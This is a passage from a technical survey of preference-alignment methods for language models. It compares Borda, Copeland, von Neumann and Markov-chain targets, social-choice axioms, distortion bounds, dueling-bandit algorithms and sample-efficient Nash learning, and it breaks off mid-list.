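Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also start from revision, but they define the target as the place where repeated revision settles down. Let u(y', y) be a number that grows as judges more strongly prefer y' to y. From the current response y, their method, Markov Chain from Human Feedback, draws the next response y' with probability proportional to

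π_ref(y'|x) · exp(u(y', y))

After many steps, the share of time spent on each response no longer depends on where the chain started. These long-run shares are the target. Koriyama and Liang prove that they exist and are unique whenever u is bounded, and that the distance to them shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. The guaranteed convergence is faster when u is closer to a difference between scores.

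In this example of the rule, u is the log odds, log[P(y' ≻ y) / P(y ≻ y')], and the reference policy produces the four responses equally often. The table compares the chain with two other policies built from the same u and reference policy. One maximizes a single score per response, its average log odds, with a KL penalty of strength 1. The other is the equilibrium of the regularized game, in which the same penalty applies to each player.

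| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.171 | 0.244 | 0.496 | 0.090 |
| Regularized game | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.088 |
| Markov chain | 0.198 | 0.342 | 0.350 | 0.110 |

The chain and the game produce similar policies, and both remove much of C's probability. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two policies nearly agree when cycles are weak. As u approaches a difference between scores, the gap between the policies shrinks faster than the part of u that scores cannot explain. They also show that, in this case, one step of either method roughly reproduces the single-score policy and the second step supplies most of the correction for cycles. The cycle in the four-option matrix is strong, so the theorem does not guarantee the close match in the table.

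The chain gives D a probability of 11%, even though every other response beats it. This share comes mainly from the reference policy, and the regularized game gives D nearly the same probability. Multiplying u by a large constant removes D's share. The chain then almost always moves to the strongest reply, as the Stackelberg follower does, and spends a third of its time on each of A, B and C.

Koriyama and Liang claim two practical advantages. A developer can build the revision step once and apply it repeatedly, whereas algorithms for the regularized game often have to sample from awkward blends of policies. The chain can also revise an answer for a user who rejects it. Their work so far consists of theory and small numerical checks, and they leave an implementation for language models to future work.

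### What speaks for each target

If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner, the von Neumann winner and the Stackelberg leader. The Borda rule may choose a different response, as the example with five judges in the first section showed. The choice among the other three targets therefore matters most when no response beats all the rest.

The Borda score is easy to compute and takes into account the size of each victory. It requires only one average per response, which an ordinary reward model roughly provides. If the opponents will come from a known distribution, the Borda score is exactly the quantity to maximize. It is less suitable when the distribution only reflects how the data happened to be sampled, or when a rival can choose its response after seeing which one the developer ships.

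*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) targets the Copeland winner because it always exists and is a simple extension of the Condorcet winner. The paper was motivated by search companies, where each comparison is a costly live experiment and a method that waits for a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision. The rule also suits data in which the majority's choice between two options is reliable but the margin is not. However, adding a duplicate option can change the winner. In the four-option matrix, adding an exact copy of A makes C the only Copeland winner, because C now beats both copies. A copy of B would make A the winner, and a copy of C would make B the winner. Dudík and colleagues regard this as a major drawback, since a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

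Copies do not affect the von Neumann winner in this way, because they share the original's weight. It also has the strongest guarantee on the list, at least an even chance on average against any opponent. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) derives it from two consistency axioms, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that it always exists and requires only pairwise comparisons. Koriyama and Liang object that it is pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. This objection is fair for a chatbot whose users are not trying to defeat it, but weaker for one tested head-to-head against competitors' models.

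The remaining disagreement is about whether to randomize. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that when there is no Condorcet winner, picking the response with the highest Borda score misrepresents the group, because a single response cannot reflect a lack of consensus. The same objection applies to the Stackelberg leader. It matters for questions of taste or opinion, where a mix of responses gives several groups a chance of seeing an answer they like. For a medical dosage or a legal deadline, users need the same answer each time. A leader that always returns B provides this, but its worst-case protection is 40% instead of 50%.

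## What the von Neumann winner guarantees and where it falls short

Kreweras wrote about the von Neumann winner in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig, 2016) proves that, apart from technical conditions, choosing the von Neumann winner is the only rule that satisfies two consistency axioms at once.

### What the axioms require

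An axiom is a condition that a method should meet for every possible set of preferences. For example, Condorcet consistency requires a method to return the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The von Neumann winner satisfies this axiom, as the previous section showed, so in the first section's example with five judges it is A, not B, the reward model's choice.

Independence of exact clones means that duplicating one option does not change the outcome for the others. If we add a copy of B to the three judges' cycle, A and C still get probability one third each, and the two copies of B split the remaining third in any proportion. A reward model fitted to equal samples of the four would instead rank A first, as in the first section's table.

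The two axioms in the 2016 theorem are population consistency and composition consistency. Population consistency requires that if two panels of judges separately lead to the same lottery, the combined panel must lead to it too. The von Neumann winner satisfies this because the combined margins are a weighted average of the two panels' margins, so a lottery that no alternative beats in either panel cannot be beaten in the combined one.

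Many sensible rules fail this test. Suppose the first panel has six judges, two for each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so every response wins one contest. The second has three judges, two ranking A-C-B and one ranking C-A-B, so A beats both others. The Copeland rule accepts A in both panels, as a joint winner in the first and alone in the second. But in the combined panel C beats both A and B five to four, so the rule picks C. The von Neumann winner of the combined panel is also C, but this doesn't violate the axiom, because always picking A was not an equilibrium in the first panel, where A loses to C.

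Composition consistency extends the clone condition to families of similar responses. Suppose B in the three judges' cycle is three versions of one answer, and every judge ranks the versions next to each other. The method must divide the probability between A, the B family and C as if the family were one response, then divide the family's third as if the three versions were the only options. Each version gets 1/9 if the judges' preferences among them form a cycle with equal margins, but if all the judges prefer the same version, it gets the whole third.

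Brandl, Brandt and Seedig also show that no deterministic rule satisfies both axioms. This is probably the best theoretical argument for accepting a lottery.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, rely on a different theorem, which Brandl and Brandt published in 2020. It concerns Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no deterministic way of ranking three or more options can combine three properties:

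- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single voter dictates the result.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Brandl and Brandt let the group rank lotteries instead of single options. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, exactly one method satisfies versions of all three properties, and it ranks the von Neumann winner first.

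Under the independence property, the comparison between two lotteries over A and B depends only on how judges compare A and B. The winning lottery can still change when another option is removed. In the three judges' cycle, A and B have equal shares, but if C is withdrawn, A gets everything. Removing an option is sure to leave the lottery unchanged only if that option has no weight, like D in the previous section's four-option matrix.

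### Smith sets

Language models can produce so many texts that one text rarely beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore use the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of options in which every member beats every option outside it. This set always exists. For a prompt asking for a summary of the French Revolution, it might contain several good summaries that all beat the rest, even though judges disagree about which is best. In the four-option matrix, the Smith set contains A, B and C.

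The von Neumann winner is Smith-consistent, meaning that it gives no probability to anything outside this set. To see why, suppose a mix gives some weight to an outsider. An opponent can copy only the part of the mix that lies inside the Smith set. The insiders then break even on average, the outsider loses to all of them, and so the mix as a whole loses. (If the mix contains no insiders, any insider beats it.)

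This argument depends only on which option wins each contest, so errors in the estimated probabilities do no harm unless they reverse a contest between an option in the Smith set and one outside it. Even then, the lottery may not change. If an error in the four-option matrix lowered A's estimated win rate against D from 55% to 45%, the Smith set would grow to include D, but the lottery would stay the same because it would still beat D 58% of the time. Liu and colleagues mention 2025 follow-up work by Zhekun Shi and others on Condorcet and Smith consistency with noisy preference matrices.

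### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested some of these properties by asking copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for their favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from invented populations, then trained one copy with a reward model and another by self-play, which rewards responses that beat the model's own samples.

| Population | Trained on a reward model | Trained by self-play |
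|---|---|---|
| Three judges rank blue-red-green, two rank red-green-blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same judges, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three judges whose rankings form a cycle | One arbitrary colour (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

Green is nobody's first choice, yet adding it changes the reward-trained model's answer from blue to red. The self-play model's answer doesn't change.

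The experiment confirms that training can reach the lottery when there are only three one-word answers, but it is far from a test on real text. The self-play model got its preference probabilities directly from a table of the comparisons, so it didn't have to predict judgments about unfamiliar responses. A tenth of each of its training batches also consisted of colours drawn evenly, which made it easier for the model to keep producing all three. It also trained for 30 epochs, compared with 4 for the reward-trained policy. However, the reward model's failure in the first row follows from the Borda theorem and isn't due to tuning.

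*Jackpot!* also shows that training on the choices of indifferent judges still leads to the right lottery if they pick either response with equal probability. This requires presenting the responses in random order.

### How much average satisfaction a method can lose

None of these axioms says how satisfied people will be with the answers they get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this for a population with different tastes. Each judge has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers y to y' with probability

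σ(η · (u(y) − u(y')))

Each judge therefore follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, although the population generally does not. η measures how reliably a judge's choices follow their utilities. If η is log 99, or about 4.6, a judge picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time.

A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy, assuming unlimited comparisons. A perfect method has a distortion of 1.

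The bound for the von Neumann winner has a short proof. Between 0 and η, the curve σ lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope L = 1/4, and above the straight line joining its two endpoints, which has slope ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. It follows that for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η · (L·u − ℓ·v)

The von Neumann winner has at least an even chance against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over judges and over both policies' responses gives

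0 ≤ η · (L · average utility of the von Neumann winner − ℓ · highest average utility)

and so

distortion ≤ L/ℓ = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η this is (1/2 + o(1))η, where o(1) shrinks to zero as η grows. For reward learning without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of (L/ℓ)². They also show that for large η the true value is at least about η, so it lies between order η and order η².

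| η | Chance of preferring a response worth 0 to one worth 1 | Bound for the von Neumann winner | Upper bound for reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| log 99 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

If judges are noisy, the two methods have similar guarantees, so the guarantees give little reason to switch. The difference becomes large only when judges reliably choose the option with higher utility, even when the gap in utility is modest.

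### Strong and weak preferences

No other method can improve on the von Neumann winner's worst case when each judge gives one comparison. This is because majority margins don't measure how much people care, which is a common objection to them.

Suppose η is log 99 and 2.3% of judges value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining judges value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the minority chooses A nearly every time and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits the judges evenly. Yet A's average utility is 0.023 and that of the others is just under 0.010, a ratio of 2.34. A method that sees only these comparisons has to guess which of the many responses is A.

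A defender of the lottery can therefore reply that the labels lack this information, so no better rule would recover it. The remedy is to collect more data. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the mix of types in the population, and that the time a judge takes to decide also gives information about how strong the preference is. With such data, a developer could also pursue goals other than average utility. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but many people would think the first is fairer.

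The model also assumes that η is the same for everyone and that utilities are comparable between people. It treats each prompt separately and assumes that every pair's win rate becomes known with enough data. A preference model for language has to predict most of these win rates, and the bound does not account for its errors.

### What the guarantee means near a reference policy

Gölz and colleagues also study policies that must stay close to a reference policy. They first model this as a hard limit on the KL divergence from the reference, and apply the same limit to the method's policy and the policy it is compared with. The bound for the Nash policy stays the same, because the proof only requires that the best policy within the limit be one of the opponents.

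Reward learning gets much worse in this setting. Its distortion can grow exponentially with η, and can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. The exponential example has three responses, of which C is both popular and heavily oversampled. The reward model mostly fits the comparisons with C and gets A and B in the wrong order. This wouldn't matter if the trained policy could produce C, but the reference policy almost never does, and the limit prevents the trained policy from moving there. The trained policy is left with A and B, and favors the wrong one because of the reward model's error.

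The example requires a large mismatch between the sampled responses and the reference policy. Developers often sample from the reference policy itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward learning can be in that case.

Most practical methods penalize distance from the reference policy instead of setting a hard limit on it. For the equilibrium of the regularized game, the guarantee then compares the Nash policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A method that always returned the reference policy would satisfy it perfectly, because that policy would be compared only with itself. With a strong penalty, the Nash policy stays close to the reference, so the guarantee mostly shows that it does well among policies at least as close.

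### Averages and groups

The bound applies to the average over the whole population, so a particular group may do much worse. The von Neumann winner never loses among all judges together, but it can lose badly within one group, and the proof then fails for that group.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a policy that takes into account the user's group memberships, which a chatbot might get from account settings or saved conversations. Their algorithm trains one policy that no fixed lottery beats by much on average within any listed group. The same bound L/ℓ then holds for every group at once, even if groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups need more data because fewer of the sampled users belong to them.

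In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with a single Nash lottery. The training comparisons were simulated from the ratings, one per person. Coffee is an easy case for personalization because people don't mind if strangers get a different coffee. Halpern and colleagues warn that on political questions, personalization may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

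### Three groups of nearly equal size

An example from Munos and colleagues shows another advantage of the lottery. A population consists of three types. Type 1 always prefers B to A, type 2 always prefers A to C, and type 3 always prefers C to B. Each type picks at random on the other two pairs. The margin between any two options therefore equals the population share of the one type that has a preference between them.

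By the rule from the previous section, each response's weight equals the margin between the other two. If type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each, the equilibrium probabilities are 1/3 + ε/2 each for A and B and 1/3 − ε for C. If all pairs are sampled equally often, the average win rates against the other two responses are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for A, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for B and 1/2 for C.

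| Shares of types 1, 2, 3 | Nash policy (A, B, C) | Response with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30.3%, 34.8%, 34.8% | 0.348, 0.348, 0.303 | A |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | three-way tie |
| 36.3%, 31.8%, 31.8% | 0.318, 0.318, 0.363 | B |

A policy that fully optimizes the reward switches from always giving A to always giving B when type 1 grows slightly beyond a third of the population, while the Nash policy hardly changes. This difference matters in practice because a sample of annotators never matches the population exactly.

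Munos and colleagues argue that the near-equal mix also reflects the population's diversity better. This is true in the example, but an option's weight doesn't always rise with its support. Only type 1 actively favours B, yet B's share rises as type 1 shrinks.

### When a bare majority takes everything

The smooth change in the example depends on the cycle. With only two responses, the lottery behaves just like the reward optimum. The answer is always A if 50.1% of judges prefer A, and always B if only 49.9% do.

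In a large population that follows a Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score beats all the others, so the lottery always chooses it. The lottery therefore does not preserve minority views in this case, although Liu and colleagues present its mixing of responses as a way to do so.

Some researchers would prefer a policy whose probabilities match people's choices, a goal called preference matching that Shi's follow-up work also addresses. Suppose judges choose among three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and choose between any two in the same proportions. A matching policy would give the answers at those rates. The von Neumann winner always gives the first, although judges prefer it to the second only 53% of the time. No change to the game's payoffs can fix this while keeping Condorcet consistency, which requires giving the first answer every time.

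Whether this counts as a fault depends on the prompt. If most judges correctly prefer the right answer to an arithmetic question, there is no reason to give the wrong one to a quarter of users. Maura-Rivero and colleagues hold that a model should return the majority's favourite in general. That is harder to defend for questions of taste. There, conditioning on groups, as Brodkey and colleagues do, serves the minority better than occasionally sampling the answer it prefers.

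### Paraphrases that are not quite identical

Independence of clones covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. The change is often harmless. For example, if judges slightly prefer a paraphrase of A to A itself and otherwise treat the two alike, the paraphrase gets A's probability, and users see the same content in different words.

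The effect can be serious near a tie. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.502, so the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on A. If someone adds a paraphrase of B that beats both A and B with probability 0.501, all the probability moves to the paraphrase. Users then get the opposite answer because the two wordings of B differ by 0.3 percentage points in how often they beat A.

The problem arises only in such close cases. When the original responses have only one von Neumann winner, each family's total share varies continuously with the margins, so sufficiently close paraphrases can shift it only slightly.

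### What the penalty does to the axioms

A penalty for leaving the reference policy softens these jumps. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game always has exactly one equilibrium. If the payoff is the probability of winning and the penalty has strength β, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, and let 51% of judges prefer A. The equilibrium gives A a probability of 52.5% when β is 0.1 and 73% when β is 0.01. With β at 0.1, the paraphrase of B would change A's share by less than one percentage point.

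With regularization, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, so the resulting policy is no longer Condorcet-consistent or Smith-consistent. This is why D still had a share of about 9% in the previous section's regularized game.

The effect of clones now depends on the reference policy. Two copies of B together get the same share as a single B if the reference policy gives them the same total probability, but a larger share if it produces the answer more often because there are more ways to phrase it. Population consistency still holds if both panels use the same reference policy and the same β, because averaging the panels' win probabilities preserves the equation above.

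The reference policy also adds preferences other than the judges'. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained language model to a rule that picks one person at random and follows their first choice, with people who wrote more text more likely to be picked. A regularized Nash policy is a compromise between that rule and the judges' lottery, and the axiomatic guarantees apply only to the lottery.

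### Objections to random answers

A lottery may give different answers to two users who ask the same question, or to one user who asks it on different days. A user can reasonably see this as arbitrary, particularly if the answer affects a decision. The guarantee that the mix as a whole never loses offers little reassurance, since the user sees only one response. In a cycle where every margin is 1/3, there is always another response that two judges in three prefer to the one drawn.

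Language models already sample their answers, so randomness itself is not new. A developer can also remove part of the problem by drawing once for each user and prompt and keeping the result, which gives each person a stable answer while the shares across the population still follow the lottery. The guarantee of an even chance still holds, because it concerns an average over users and requires only that the draw doesn't depend on who is asking. People who think everyone should get the same answer will still want a fixed response, such as the Stackelberg leader's.

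## Finding a winner with few comparisons

The definitions in the last two sections assume the preference probabilities are known. In practice, they have to be estimated from comparisons, and each comparison uses resources such as an annotator's time or a live test on users. Measuring every pair equally well wastes most of the comparisons on options with no real chance of winning.

### The dueling bandit

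The standard model of this problem is the dueling bandit, in which a learner picks two of K options each round and sees only which one wins. Option i beats option j with a fixed, unknown probability P(i ≻ j). The learner may pick the same option twice, which gives it no information but is sensible once it has found a good option. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) traces the model to a 2009 paper by Yue and Joachims, who built on search engine experiments in which comparisons between two rankings indicated quality more reliably than absolute usage statistics.

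Regret measures the cost of learning. It adds up, over T rounds, how far the chosen options fell short of the best one. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Each definition of "best" gives a different regret:

- The Condorcet regret of a duel between i and j is [P(c ≻ i) − 1/2] + [P(c ≻ j) − 1/2], where c is the Condorcet winner.
- The Copeland regret is 2s(c) − s(i) − s(j), where s(i) is the share of the other options that i beats and c is a Copeland winner.
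- The von Neumann regret compares the whole run with the single option k that would have done best against it: the maximum over k of Σ_t ½[m(k, i_t) + m(k, j_t)]. Here i_t and j_t are the options in round t, and m is again the margin.

In the four-option matrix from the section on targets, A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, so there is no Condorcet winner and the Condorcet regret is undefined. The other two regrets differ greatly when the learner repeats the same duel in every round.

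| Duel in every round | Copeland regret per round | Von Neumann regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| B against B | 0 | 0.20 |
| C against C | 0 | 0.40 |
| A against B | 0 | 0.10 |
| B against D | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| A against D | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Two independent draws from the von Neumann winner | 0 | 0 |

A learner that settles on C has no Copeland regret, since C is a joint Copeland winner, but its von Neumann regret grows by 0.40 a round because B beats C 70% of the time. Copeland regret for a duel with D is also the same whichever of the three Copeland winners D faces. The mix in the last row does well on both measures only because all three of its options happen to be Copeland winners.

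These definitions count both options in a duel, which Hilgendorf calls strong regret, while weak regret counts only the better one. Suppose C beat B with probability 0.7 instead of losing to it. C would then be the Condorcet winner, and a duel between C and D would have a strong regret of 0.45 and a weak regret of zero. Weak regret makes sense when a poor second option does no harm, as when a user takes the better of two suggestions. It's also easier to keep low. Hilgendorf cites a 2017 result by Chen and Frazier that, when there is a Condorcet winner, expected weak regret can stay below a constant however long the learner runs.

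### Copeland Confidence Bound

Zoghi and colleagues designed two algorithms for Copeland regret. The first, Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), works as follows in round t:

1. For each pair, take the observed win rate of i over j and add and subtract √(α ln t / n). Here n is the number of duels the pair has had so far, and α is a constant above 1/2. The upper ends form an optimistic matrix and the lower ends a pessimistic one.
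2. For each option, count the opponents against which its optimistic win rate is at least 1/2. Pick a candidate at random from the options with the highest count.
3. Set aside the opponents that already beat the candidate beyond doubt. From the rest, pick as challenger the option with the highest optimistic chance of beating the candidate.
4. Hold the duel and update the win rates.

Once all of the candidate's contests are settled, every remaining opponent has an optimistic chance below 1/2 of beating it. The candidate's chance against itself is exactly 1/2, so it becomes its own challenger. If it is a Copeland winner, regret stops growing.

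The full algorithm also keeps shortlists, which account for most of the theoretical gain. The learner can rule out an option once it has confirmed one more loss than a Copeland winner has in total. In the four-option matrix each winner loses once, so two confirmed losses eliminate D. With α = 0.51, around round 10,000, it takes about 24 duels to confirm that C beats D, and about 1,900 each to confirm that A and B do. The learner can skip one of the two long contests, which saves nearly half of D's duels. The intervals widen slowly with ln t, so D will need rechecking, and the shortlist limits most rechecks to the two opponents that have already beaten it.

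The expected regret of CCB is at most of order

[K² + (C + L) · K · ln T] / Δ²

where C is the number of Copeland winners and L the number of contests each of them loses. Δ is the smallest gap between a win probability and 1/2 that matters for telling winners from the rest. Earlier algorithms that did without a Condorcet winner had bounds of order K² log T. The theorem assumes that no two options tie exactly, although the proof needs less. It is enough that no winner ties with a non-winner, and that every non-winner loses more contests than the winners do.

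This definition of Δ makes the bound much smaller in practice, because a near-tie between two mediocre options no longer inflates it. For the 136 search rankers described earlier, using the smallest gap between any two rankers would make the bound 1,419 times as large.

The number of duels needed must grow with K, because an option that has never appeared in a duel might beat all the others, and trying every option once takes at least K/2 duels. This argument does not show whether the bound's dependence on the gaps is the best possible.

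### A version for many options

The K² term in CCB's bound doesn't grow with T, but it can dominate in any real experiment because ln T grows so slowly. Zoghi and colleagues give the example of Bing, which ran 200 experiments at a time. With K = 200, K · ln T would reach K² only after the number of rounds exceeded the age of the universe in nanoseconds.

Their second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB), removes this term. To score an option, it draws a random opponent and repeats the duel until it is clear which is better. The option gets 1 if it is better and 0 if not. The average of these scores is the option's share of contests won, so an ordinary bandit algorithm for numerical rewards can find the option with the highest average.

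The expected regret is of order K · (L + log K) · log T / Δ_min², again assuming no ties. Part of the proof is a counting argument that at most 2d + 1 options can each lose d or fewer contests. If n options each lose at most d contests, they lose at most nd in total. They play n(n − 1)/2 contests among themselves, each with one loser, so n(n − 1)/2 ≤ nd, which gives n ≤ 2d + 1.

In SCB's bound, Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two options. SCB can spend a long time deciding which of two nearly equal options is better even when both are far from winning, while CCB would leave that question undecided. Zoghi and colleagues did not find a way to combine the advantages of the two algorithms.

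In simulated duels between five search rankers, chosen so that none beats all the others, CCB had the lowest regret of the six algorithms compared. Relative Upper Confidence Bound, which assumes a Condorcet winner, accumulated regret in proportion to the number of rounds. On an artificial problem with 500 options, three of which formed a cycle and beat everything else, SCB did substantially better than CCB. In a third test, which had a Condorcet winner, CCB had slightly lower regret than Relative Upper Confidence Bound, so dropping the assumption did not increase regret there. These results support the theory, but they come from three fixed preference matrices, one of them built to test SCB's scaling, so they don't show how often each algorithm would win in practice.

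The same search data suggest that the choice of regret matters. The Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of the sampled matrices, so a learner that found the Borda winner would often have chosen an option with positive Copeland regret.

### Two learners playing each other

A von Neumann winner is a mix of options, so the learner has to find good probabilities and not just a good option. Ailon and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this, called sparring, in 2014. One learner picks the first option in each duel and a second learner picks the other. The learner whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives −1. Both run a bandit algorithm that does nearly as well as its best fixed choice in hindsight, even if an adversary sets the rewards.

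It takes two lines to see why this works. Let R be the most that either learner can fall short of its best fixed choice. For every option k,

Σ_t [m(k, j_t) − m(i_t, j_t)] ≤ R and Σ_t [m(k, i_t) − m(j_t, i_t)] ≤ R

Adding the two cancels the second terms, because m(i, j) = −m(j, i). Half of what remains is the von Neumann regret, so this regret is also at most R.

Dudík and colleagues extended sparring to problems with context, such as the query a user typed. The learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies, each of which picks a single option for each context. Their algorithm SparringEXP4.P has regret of order

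√(K · T · ln(|Π|/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This grows faster with T than the Copeland bounds do, but it contains no gaps. If two options differ by 0.001, the factor 1/Δ² in a Copeland bound can reach a million, while the sparring bound doesn't change. It also allows ties, and it holds even if an adversary changes the preferences in every round.

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies, but the algorithm stores a weight for each policy, which is infeasible for a set as large as all decision trees of a certain size. Dudík and colleagues therefore give two algorithms that assume a classification oracle, a procedure that takes a list of contexts with a loss for each option and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Ordinary classifier training is a rough substitute for this oracle.

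Both algorithms first collect m duels between randomly chosen options. After each duel they estimate the full preference matrix by writing K² times the result (+1 or −1) in the entry for that pair and zero everywhere else. Each ordered pair comes up with probability 1/K², so the estimate is right on average, though extremely noisy. They then look for a von Neumann winner of the estimated game:

- SparringFPL lets two learners spar on the stored data. In each step both choose the policy that would have done best against everything the other has played so far, after adding some random noise to the totals.
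- ProjectedGD adjusts one mix of policies step by step against its strongest opponent. After each adjustment it moves the result back to the nearest mix that the policies can produce, which takes many further calls to the oracle.

SparringFPL and ProjectedGD both need on the order of (K²/ε²) · ln(|Π|/δ) duels to find a mix that no policy beats with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. SparringFPL needs about (K⁶/ε⁴) · ln(|Π|/δ) oracle calls and ProjectedGD about K⁸/ε⁴. With ten options and ε = 0.1, the figure for ProjectedGD is a trillion, leaving out constants. The methods are efficient only in the theoretical sense that the number of calls is polynomial. Used online, with the exploration phase first, they have regret of order K^(2/3) · T^(2/3) · ln(|Π|/δ)^(1/3), which is worse than SparringEXP4.P's. Dudík and colleagues point out that random exploration has a practical advantage for the many companies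 that can't update their data collection after every click.

Hilgendorf's overview lists two follow-ups from 2016 for fixed preference probabilities. Wu and Liu's Double Thompson Sampling targets the Copeland winner, and work by Balsubramani and colleagues addresses the von Neumann winner.

### Learning a Nash policy from samples

None of these bounds is much use for a language model, because K would be the number of possible responses. Newer results replace K with a measure of how complicated the preferences are, and they rely on the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The target is the Nash policy of the regularized game, where the first player's payoff is

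P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

If both players use the Nash policy, the payoff is 1/2. The duality gap of a policy is 1/2 minus its payoff against its strongest opponent, though some papers use twice this value. Regret is the sum of the gaps of the policies learned in successive rounds. Unlike strong regret, it doesn't depend on the second response in each comparison, so a learner can draw that response from a poor policy without increasing its regret.

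Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, credit Ye and colleagues (2024) with the earlier results for this setting. Ye and colleagues' online method has regret of order √T. Their offline method, which learns from a fixed dataset, needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a gap of ε. Both handle uncertainty in classical ways. The online method is optimistic and seeks out comparisons whose outcomes are uncertain, while the offline method is pessimistic and avoids relying on poorly supported estimates. Both approaches take a lot of computation with a large model.

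Wu and colleagues show that the learner can skip this step. In each round their algorithm draws a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks a judge to compare them. It then fits a preference model to all labels so far by maximum likelihood and moves to the Nash policy of the fitted model, with no bonus for uncertainty. The regret is of order

e^(1/β) · d · log(N · T/δ)

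N is the number of candidate preference models, and d, the eluder dimension, measures how long a sequence of comparisons can be while each result remains hard to predict from the earlier ones. In the offline setting, the number of comparisons needed falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, so halving the gap ε takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

Two effects of the penalty explain the improvement. First, whatever the preferences are, the probability the Nash policy gives a response is within a factor of e^(1/β) of the probability the reference policy gives it. Samples from the reference policy therefore cover everything the Nash policy could produce. Second, a small error in the estimated preferences causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. The squared error after t labels is around 1/t, so the losses over T rounds add up to about ln T. If the loss were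 proportional to the error itself, it would be around 1/√t per round and add up to about 2√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the totals are about 9 with the square and 200 without it.

The theorem assumes that the true preference function is among the candidates, and that the developer can find the best fit and solve the resulting game exactly, which requires a minimax oracle. The offline result also needs coverage, meaning that any pair of responses the reference policy might produce must be reasonably common in the data. For open-ended text, "the data" can only mean the distribution that generated the dataset, since any finite dataset leaves out nearly all possible responses.

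The bound's main weakness is the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. For β = 0.01 it has 44 digits, which is too large for the bound to be informative. The simulations used β = 1, with six possible responses and five-dimensional features. Greedy sampling had similar regret to optimistic methods, though slightly higher in the long run. For general preferences, the comparison used a simplified tournament version of Ye and colleagues' method because the original was too hard to implement.

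### Exploring on purpose

An exponential factor in an upper bound could be a flaw in the proof. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that for one popular type of method it is not. They study INPO, which updates the policy directly from sampled pairs without fitting a preference model. They construct a problem on which INPO's duality gap stays above a fixed constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

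4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β))

where n is the number of samples per round. With β = 0.01 and δ = 1/2, this allows about nine billion samples without real progress. The policy has to see certain responses to learn how an opponent could beat it, and sampling from its own outputs almost never produces them.

Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy whose only job is to find informative responses. Each round has three steps:

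1. Collect pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimate how often each response beats the current policy.
2. Update the policy from these estimates, with an extra term that rewards it for keeping its own recent responses likely. This stops it from moving too far at once.
3. Choose a new explorer that samples where the updated policy could still differ most from some alternative, given how tightly the data so far constrain that difference.

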